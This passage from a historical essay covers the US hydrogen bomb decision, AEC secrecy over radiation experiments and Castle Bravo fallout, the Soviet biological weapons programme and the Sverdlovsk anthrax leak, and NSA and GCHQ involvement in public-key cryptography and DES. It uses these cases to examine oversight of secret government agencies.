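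Steury also found that none of the office's roughly 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with the Soviet bomb. Outsiders might have caught the mistake, and some had. The Franck report said in 1945 that the monopoly would last only a few years. The government did, however, build a system that could reveal its error. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, had pressed for a way to detect foreign tests, and the National Security Archive dates the first routine version to the spring of 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days.

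### The case against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test revived interest in the "Super", a weapon that would use a fission bomb to fuse hydrogen nuclei and produce a much larger explosion. A few physicists, chiefly Edward Teller, had wanted to build it since 1942. Strauss now urged his fellow commissioners to do so, and they asked the General Advisory Committee for its view.

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) explained that in a hydrogen bomb, the heat of a fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a scarcer form that burns more easily. Reactors would have to make the tritium. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, but the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon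 within five years. Once the ignition problem was solved, designers could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap, so the only limit would be what an aircraft or ship could carry. The committee expected weapons hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, able to destroy hundreds of square miles.

None of the eight supported an all-out effort. They were not against atomic weapons as such, and the same report called for more fissionable material and for bombs suited to the battlefield. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They argued that:

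- it was useful only for destroying very large areas, so using it meant deciding to slaughter civilians, and it "might become a weapon of genocide";
- a few such bombs might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world;
- an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and if the Russians did use a Super, the existing stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return;
- renouncing it would set an example of limits on war.

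Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the decision to renounce it to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a test.

All eight members present also recommended declassifying enough information for the president to explain the choice to the public. The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer that, reluctantly, he could not conclude that the country should hold back. The scientists were therefore less united than they appeared in the report.

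### The replies

The AEC's commissioners split three to two against the Super. They told Truman, in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, that the problem "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". Strauss, who was in the minority, argued in his own *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that if the United States gave up the weapon, probably only the Soviet Union would have it. He did not expect a "government of atheists" to be moved by morality, or the Kremlin to believe an American promise. He added that reversing the decision later, in a crisis, might look like preparation for war. He also reported new studies that found it would take many hundreds of such bombs to pollute the atmosphere dangerously, not the ten or so the commissioners had first feared.

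Teller's view had barely changed since 1945, when he told Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, nobody could do more than delay it by some years. He lobbied scientists and legislators in the autumn of 1949. That November Senator McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, took up the cause in a letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He accused the Super's opponents of contradicting themselves by calling it uniquely terrible while saying ordinary atomic bombs could match it. By his figures, it would take 143 fission bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

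McMahon's charge of contradiction is weaker than it sounds, because a weapon can be monstrous and still add little if the enemy has few targets large enough to need it. McMahon himself gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad as about 120 and 110 square miles. His objection to the pledge was stronger. Since 1946 the United States had told the world that only strict inspection could make atomic disarmament safe, and the opponents now proposed to rely on "a mere paper pledge" for the worst weapon of all.

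The General Advisory Committee and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed mainly over what would happen if only the Soviet Union had the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. The committee thought the United States could tolerate that for a time, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable".

### Seven minutes at the White House

Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who had become secretary of state. Acheson had helped write the original plan for international control and listened at length to both sides, but he told his staff that he could not follow Oppenheimer's argument. Arneson remembered him asking, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" Arneson and two State Department colleagues drafted the paper that went to the three men. It recommended working towards a test, deciding on production later, reviewing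 national strategy and making a public announcement. Lilienthal wanted the review to come before the decision, but Acheson thought there was no time.

The urgency came partly from a leak. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, mentioned the superbomb on television while discussing the need to keep atomic secrets. Newspapers reported the remark, and calls for a decision grew.

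The three men saw Truman on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short. By Arneson's account, the president asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Arneson believed Truman had made up his mind long before.

In his public statement in January 1950, Truman said only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal, held in the *President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) told the AEC to find out whether the weapon was feasible and asked that no further official information be released. On 2 February British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, according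 to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Most Americans had already taken the January statement to mean that Truman had ordered the bomb built, so the secrecy of the second order hid the scale of the effort but not its aim.

About forty people had a formal part in the decision on the Super, counting the president, the eight advisers who met, the five commissioners, Acheson and Johnson, the State Department's three drafters, the Joint Chiefs and the whole Joint Committee. That was more people than took part in the decision to bomb Hiroshima, and some opposed the project. McMahon, its leading advocate in Congress, wanted Truman to announce the Super at the United Nations and wrote that the people of New York were "entitled to know" what a Soviet one could do to them. The project's leading scientific opponents also asked for a public debate, but none took place until after the decision.

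### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been studying thermonuclear weapons for some years before Truman announced the American programme, and in 1948 a group that included Andrei Sakharov began work on a design. Sakharov later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident and had no reason to flatter its leaders or excuse Washington. He wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin, who would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Truman's announcement may still have sped up the Soviet programme, since the Soviet government ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb less than four weeks later.

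Restraint would not necessarily have been dangerous. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the General Advisory Committee had been basically right to advise restraint. The United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952, and at about the same time it tested a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more than twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet device of August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons and, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, came as a shock to American intelligence. The Soviet Union did not test a weapon of the more powerful American type until November 1955. If the United States had waited for the 1953 test before starting its thermonuclear programme, it could have responded with its large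 fission bombs and would at worst have been slightly behind for a short time.

Unlike Truman, York knew how the race had come out. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's 1949 design would not work, and the successful design dates from early 1951. If Soviet physicists had found the successful design first, waiting would have looked reckless. Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a mutual pledge remains the hardest to judge, because nobody put it to the Soviet government.

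Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb later counted against him. In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently stepped down as the Joint Committee's executive director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC, now chaired by Strauss, withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance in June 1954, after a hearing that dealt at length with his opposition to the bomb. Scientists who advised the government on secret matters could see what might happen to someone who gave unwelcome advice, and they could not appeal to the public without breaking the law.

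Truman had news of the 1952 test sent at once to President-elect Dwight Eisenhower, according to the *Official History of the USAEC*. This was an improvement on 1945, when Truman himself had become president without being kept similarly informed.

### Secrecy to prevent embarrassment

The AEC made bombs and also decided how much radiation people could safely receive. Later it both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Its critics said an agency with a mission will underestimate the risks of that mission, and the same worry now applies to agencies that both use and test AI.

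The AEC inherited a plutonium experiment on hospital patients from the Army. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successors injected 18 patients to learn how the body retains and excretes plutonium. The results helped set safety limits for plant workers. There is almost no evidence that the patients knew what they were being injected with.

The new commission's senior staff stopped such experiments but also hid what had happened. In 1947 the general manager ruled that doctors should experiment on patients only with their informed consent and where there was some hope of benefit, a demanding standard for the time. On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote that the AEC should release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson. Such papers were to be marked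 "secret". Staff at first read the rule so broadly that they applied it to routine checks on plant workers and accidental exposures. Another colonel then narrowed it to cases where someone had introduced the material on purpose, according to a note on the Department of Energy's *DOE Openness* site.

These papers became fully public only in the 1990s, when President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which reported in 1995. In the chapter *The AEC's Reaction*, ACHRE concluded that the AEC had kept the plutonium injections secret "evidently for reasons not directly related to national security". The secrecy prevented the patients and their families from objecting or suing. It also made the new rules less effective, since doctors elsewhere had little chance to hear of them.

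The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) identified about 4,000 radiation experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small tracer doses that probably harmed nobody. *Military Medical Ethics, Volume 2* describes one series in which more than 70 boys at the Fernald State School in Massachusetts ate cereal containing radioactive iron or calcium. The AEC and Quaker Oats sponsored the studies together. The doses were low, but letters to the parents did not mention radiation. Other agencies ran similar experiments, and doctors outside secret programmes also often ignored consent in those years. Concentrated control added the power to hide the evidence for almost half a century.

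### Castle Bravo

In its 1949 report, the General Advisory Committee warned of "very grave contamination problems" from hydrogen bombs. McMahon dismissed this as an argument added to pad the case. On 1 March 1954, the AEC and the military tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that the more common form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls, on 28 American servicemen at a weather station and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The Navy took two days or more to evacuate the islanders.

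On 11 March the AEC announced that some people had been "unexpectedly exposed" and that all were reported well. Many of the islanders soon lost hair and developed burns. At a press conference on 31 March, Strauss still said that they appeared well and happy. He also suggested that the boat must have been inside the danger zone, but it had been outside. One of its 23 crew died that September. The AEC did not publish a full account until February 1955, when it reported that the fallout had seriously contaminated some 7,000 square miles.

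The AEC had one respectable reason to say little, since the make-up of the ash reveals how a bomb works. The physicist Joseph Rotblat inferred the design from measurements by Japanese scientists. But people downwind needed to know their dose and the size of the dangerous area, which reveal much less about the design. The AEC also wanted to continue testing, and a frank account would have strengthened the growing demand for a ban. Outsiders could not tell how much each motive mattered. The agency's structure made matters worse, as its safety science had started out weak. According to *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, the wartime programme had confined the life sciences to a supporting role, and the AEC did not give them their own division until late 1947.

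### A strong overseer that was also an advocate

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was in many ways the kind of overseer that critics of secret programmes ask for. Its members had clearance, a permanent staff, a legal right to information and the power to write laws, and many of them served long enough to become experts. In 1950 the committee published a staff study of the hydrogen bomb and international control, which gave the public some of the background it had lacked (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950). In 1957 it held long public hearings on fallout, at which scientists openly disagreed about risks that the AEC had played down.

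The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy may have done its best work on weapons in Europe. At the end of 1960 its members visited NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, sometimes with only one American sentry to prevent unauthorised use. Their report led the Kennedy administration to fit electronic locks to the weapons. Only an overseer with full access could have found this problem, and the committee got results without making the details public.

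But the committee also wanted more of nearly everything the AEC produced. McMahon had pushed for the hydrogen bomb harder than most generals, and his successors championed nuclear submarines and civilian reactors. When members criticised the AEC, it was often for moving too slowly. A committee whose standing in Congress depends on a technology has reasons to promote it, even when fully informed. Few other legislators had access to the secrets, so few could challenge the committee.

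The conflict sharpened after 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors. The AEC now had to both encourage and license this industry. In 1956 its expert committee on reactor safety doubted that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit could operate without endangering the public. The AEC approved construction and withheld the committee's report. This time the Joint Committee acted as an overseer should, and the next year it wrote a law that made such reports public and required hearings. The AEC still held back bad news. In 1965 its study found that a severe accident at a large reactor could be worse than previously estimated, but the AEC did not release the papers until 1973.

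By then environmental groups and the courts had become involved. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the law on environmental review. At hearings that began in 1972, lawyers for the reactors' opponents revealed that some of the AEC's specialists doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work, and that managers had discouraged them from saying so. The Joint Committee had been gentle with the AEC, but these challenges succeeded, largely because civilian reactors, unlike bombs, had a public record that opponents could examine and dispute.

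Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while weapons and research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy. One motive was distrust of a regulator that also promoted the industry it regulated. Another was the oil crisis of 1973, after which the government wanted a single agency for all energy research. The new regulator covered only civilian reactors, so the body that made nuclear weapons continued to judge the safety of its own plants. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and divided its work among several other committees.

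## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1973 to 1992

While Congress was breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, the Soviet government was expanding a biological weapons programme that no Soviet court, newspaper or opposition party could question. The Soviet military had worked on these weapons, which spread disease, since about 1928. From 1975 this work broke an international treaty, so the government hid it from other countries and from most of its own officials.

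The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. They interviewed about a dozen scientists from the programme but warn of large gaps, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Russia keeps the archives closed and has made it a crime to reveal anything about the work. Much of the other evidence comes from defectors and from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee.

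### Signing the treaty and expanding the programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention took effect in March 1975.

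Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that cheated therefore did not risk being caught by inspectors. The Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed.

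The programme expanded partly because Soviet biology was weak, which was itself a result of state control. Stalin and his successor Nikita Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and by 1970 Soviet biologists were far behind the West. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for modern biology. Ovchinnikov advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He is quoted as saying that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal.

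General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological work since the 1950s, supported Ovchinnikov. Some officials in the Defence Ministry thought biological weapons pointless for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas concludes that the ministry's General Staff probably settled the matter itself, because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the generals. Former planners said the Politburo rarely challenged the generals' requests.

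### Biopreparat and the size of the programme

The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each ran part of the programme, as did Biopreparat, a new organisation that officially did civilian research. Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, meant to start production only if a major war seemed near.

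Estimates of the workforce are poor. One reviewer of the 2012 history puts it at as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992. That figure may count everyone who ever worked in the programme, as the Manhattan Project's total hires do, in which case far fewer worked in it at any one time.

The best-known witness is Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. He wrote in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of biological agents for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg disagrees about the target. He found that Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the weapons must have been meant for Europe and China. Despite reports of a biological warhead for long-range missiles, he and Zilinskas found that none was completed.

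Alibek could have been wrong about this without lying. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions, according to Zilinskas, and the Defence Ministry planned how to use the weapons. Alibek told PBS that the ministry's sites stored the weapons. He is therefore probably a better witness on Biopreparat's laboratories than on war plans.

Secrecy was even stricter for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because the treaty was about to make the biological programme illegal. Staff needed a special clearance, and Zilinskas thinks that even in the General Staff only a few people knew about the programme when its expansion was being discussed. Most officials who might have objected to violating the treaty did not know about the violation.

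### What the programme's leaders believed about American compliance

All the Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons programme. Some thought the briefings crude propaganda. Zilinskas suspects that senior intelligence officers knew the Americans had ended their programme but did not pass this on. Military intelligence reports often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money. An official who doubted such a report would have had little evidence to dispute it.

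American openness did not convince the Soviet side either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research. He later complained that the visit had been superficial.

The United States had also given Moscow a reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing, which contradicted the president's policy. Almost nobody supervised the operation, and the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971. The messages had ended by the middle of that year.

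Nobody knows how much harm the American messages did. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the operation "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the deception enlarged an existing programme. But the Central Committee papers he obtained, which date from 1986 to 1992, never mention the messages, and Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme.

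### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the south of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), then a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), people who had worked in the programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

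The military did not tell the local health authorities that they were dealing with anthrax, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more lives had they known. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, after at least 14 people had died. Among those who died, illness most often began nine or ten days after exposure, and in one case 43 days after. A warning on 2 April would have let doctors give antibiotics to people who had breathed in the spores but still felt well.

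Once doctors had identified the disease, they quickly gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated most of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible in the worst-hit district. But the authorities wrongly blamed contaminated meat, so some of the effort went into burning uninspected meat at checkpoints and putting up posters warning people about sick animals. The KGB took away the hospital records.

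The Soviet government gave the same explanation abroad. It had some plausibility, because anthrax had been common among the region's livestock for decades and animals south of the city had died of it that April. American intelligence agencies rejected the explanation but disagreed about what had happened instead. In the U.S. State Department's 1980 *Intelligence Assessment*, most of the agencies represented judged it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but thought the evidence of current production inadequate.

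The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to look at the evidence, and he doubted the agency's conclusion. The American government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated and probably added to his doubts. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, attributing 79 to eating bad meat and the rest to skin contact. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He was a capable and independent critic, but the Soviet government had selected most of the evidence available to him.

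### How Meselson's team located the source

Meselson had been asking for permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk since before 1986. His team finally went there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, described in the journal *Science* how they reconstructed the outbreak without the missing hospital records. They used:

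- a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families;
- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims;
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies;
- hospital lists and a few case histories;
- interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors, mainly to find out where they had been before they fell ill.

This gave them 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The team knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77, including some survivors, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it.

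The evidence for the date came from five men who neither lived nor worked in the area but had all attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening, so they must have breathed in the spores by day that week. Weather records from the city's airport showed a wind blowing along the strip for most of that Monday. For the rest of April, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of readings. Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory. Bad meat is unlikely to have caused cases that lay along the path of the wind.

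The study established where the anthrax came from but not what Compound 19 was doing with it. The team estimated that very little had escaped, which was consistent with defensive research that the treaty allowed. American intelligence analysts thought the release must have been far larger, and Alibek said the site made anthrax on an industrial scale. The team also could not explain why none of the patients were under 24.

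The Russian Defence Ministry continued to deny responsibility. In 1998 one of its generals, Valentin Yevstigneyev, said that his computer analysis favoured a plot to discredit the laboratory as the explanation. He also argued that the base could not have been the source because nobody there had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19.

### What ministers and diplomats knew

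Even the region's Communist Party chief, Boris Yeltsin, said he had been deceived about the accident. He said he went to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. According to Yeltsin, he believed this had been done, but the military had moved the work to another region. He had reason to play down his own part, and he admitted knowing about weapons work in the city. But Wampler and Blanton confirm that the military built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan after the accident.

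It is harder to say what the diplomats knew. In March 1980 the Foreign Ministry gave the American embassy a formal reply about Sverdlovsk that condemned the United States for raising the matter. The embassy's report, printed as the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, does not show whether the officials who delivered the reply believed it. Many of them may have, because few civilians had clearance to know about the programme.

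By 1990 the most senior diplomats knew about the programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes papers from Katayev's collection that record a dispute that January. The Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft that proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's earlier statements that it had no biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording. Katayev and another Central Committee staff member complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information, even though he had sent it only to other Soviet officials.

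The papers also show how Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, came to lie to the Americans. In May 1990 he told US Secretary of State James Baker that he didn't think the accusations could be true but would check. In late July, officials met in the office of Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, to write the reply. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, writing that lying was always unproductive.

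Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove beyond doubt that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew about the programme while he was denying it to Western leaders. As early as November 1986, the leadership had discussed destroying the stockpiles but keeping the rest of the programme. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear before 15 May 1990, when Zaikov sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. On either account, Gorbachev knew something by the time President George H. W. Bush raised the subject privately at Camp David on 2 June.

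But Gorbachev may not have known the truth. Hoffman calls Zaikov's letter very selective and sees it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their president. Leitenberg agrees that military officers habitually lied to Gorbachev. He adds that Gorbachev was losing power during those months and had turned to hardliners for support, so even an accurate report might not have led him to act.

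### Defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the programme's enormous scale. Until then Western governments had suspected that a programme existed but had seriously underestimated it. On 14 May 1990, by Hoffman's dating, the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow, which prompted Zaikov's letter the next day. Western experts visited some of the facilities in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

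Yeltsin, now president of Russia, privately told Bush in February 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In April he banned the biological weapons work. The Russian newspaper *Izvestiya* drew the conclusion in its headline: "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived" (listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*). In May, Yeltsin said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility for the outbreak.

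Yeltsin's decree did not give him control of the programme, and the officers who ran it stayed in their posts even though he had promised to dismiss them. That August the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart to express concern about the programme, according to The Spectator (1993). In September Russia agreed to let foreigners into its military laboratories, but talks on the arrangements dragged on until 1996 and then ended. Three main military sites were still closed in 2014, so outsiders cannot tell whether all the work stopped. Russia again officially maintains that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

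Very little of this dangerous knowledge seems to have spread to other countries; Leitenberg found virtually no proliferation. A defender of concentrated control could cite this in its favour. Secrecy may have helped contain the knowledge, but so did the American and European programmes that later paid to convert Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work.

### How far the lesson applies to democracies

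The Soviet programme lacked checks that most democracies have. Bereaved families in Sverdlovsk could not sue the army in an independent court, and no opposition party could promise an inquiry. The press began to ask questions only when Gorbachev relaxed censorship. In August 1990 *Literaturnaya Gazeta* demanded an investigation, in an article that The Black Vault reproduces in English translation. The article began with an American novelist's account of the US Army's denials after 6,400 sheep died near a weapons testing ground in Utah in 1968. The Army admitted a mistake after eight months, by that account, whereas the admission about Sverdlovsk took thirteen years. American officials also concealed harm, as the AEC's plutonium files show, but they had to hide it from independent courts, opposition politicians and a freer press.

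The Soviet programme is a better guide to how an agency can mislead its own government than to how long a democracy could hide a similar treaty violation. The Defence Ministry ran the weapons programme and also supplied the intelligence that justified it, so politicians had no independent source against which to check the programme or the intelligence. The same could happen in a democracy if the only people with clearance worked for the agency concerned. The problem is harder to correct under one-party rule, as in the Soviet Union then or China now.

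Soviet insiders also had fewer choices than American ones. Pasechnik left his country to find someone who would act on what he knew, while an American official could at least try a congressional committee or an inspector general. Official confirmation came only after Yeltsin, a political rival of Gorbachev's, took over, and he had little reason to protect his predecessor's denials. Elections regularly bring in such people, but a new leader still has to find out what the agencies are doing. Yeltsin said that some of his own experts had done everything they could to stop him from finding out.

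## The NSA and cryptography, 1970 to 2017

Unlike hydrogen bombs and anthrax weapons, codes are useful to civilian institutions such as hospitals and banks. Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies did nearly all the serious work on cryptography, the science of making codes. In the United States that agency was the NSA, which both protects American messages and reads foreign ones. These jobs can conflict when an employee finds a weakness in a widely used code, because announcing it helps the code's users but keeping it secret helps the agency eavesdrop.

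### Public-key cryptography

Two people exchanging coded messages used to have to agree on a secret key beforehand, and armies spent heavily on delivering keys safely. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a different key that decrypts it. The best-known version, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. In a toy example with the primes 3 and 11, the receiver publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder, 4. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the secret exponent, 7, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

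In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, showed that such a system was possible in principle. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces the idea to a wartime researcher at Bell Telephone, who had suggested that the receiver of a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it. Ellis did not know how to do the same with numbers. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a method for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept the work of all three men secret.

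American academics then made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public keys in 1976, with a method like Williamson's, and Ralph Merkle had reached a similar idea independently. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found RSA in 1977, four years after Cocks found what The Aperiodical calls essentially the same thing. In December 1997, a few days after Ellis died, GCHQ put online the first of six papers its researchers had written between 1970 and 1987. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the method in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

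Because GCHQ kept its discovery secret, Britain lost the credit and the chance of valuable patents. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* says that GCHQ also gained little from the discovery, because it reportedly hesitated to use a method that it wasn't sure was secure. Publication would have helped GCHQ judge the method's security, since academics spent the following decades trying to break RSA and mostly failed. GCHQ's researchers also seem to have missed the idea of digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman proposed. Digital signatures let a receiver check who sent a message, and online commerce depends on them.

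In his 1987 paper, Ellis defended the secrecy by arguing that cryptography, unlike other sciences, is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. If foreign governments had learned of public-key cryptography in 1973, GCHQ might have found their messages harder to read. But the secret lasted only about three years before Diffie and Hellman published, and few people then had computers fast enough to use the method. GCHQ could not have known that outsiders would catch up so quickly.

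### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for an encryption method to protect unclassified government data. (The bureau later became NIST, which now also houses the government's civilian AI testing centre.) IBM submitted a design, and the bureau, which had little expertise in encryption, asked the NSA to evaluate it. The design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

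Critics soon suspected that DES had been deliberately weakened. Its keys are 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys, while the earlier IBM code it was based on used 128-bit keys. Someone had also changed the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to scramble data, without explaining why. IBM withheld some of its design criteria because the NSA had asked it to.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would protect unclassified data for at least five to ten years. Experts disagreed about how soon a machine could try every key. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a search would take between six months and ten years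 on equipment costing $10 million to $12 million. One predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. In 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

Experts still disagree about the short DES key. In 2014 seven outside specialists reviewed NIST's record on cryptography, and their separate assessments appear in NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, knew of no technical reason to cut the key from a proposed 64 bits to 56, which made trying every key 256 times quicker. He thought the cut might be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives. Steven Lipner of Microsoft pointed out that a shorter key made DES easier to build into the chips of the 1970s. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer,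 extrapolated back from the growth of computing power and estimated that 56 bits had been adequate only until 1977, the year the standard appeared.

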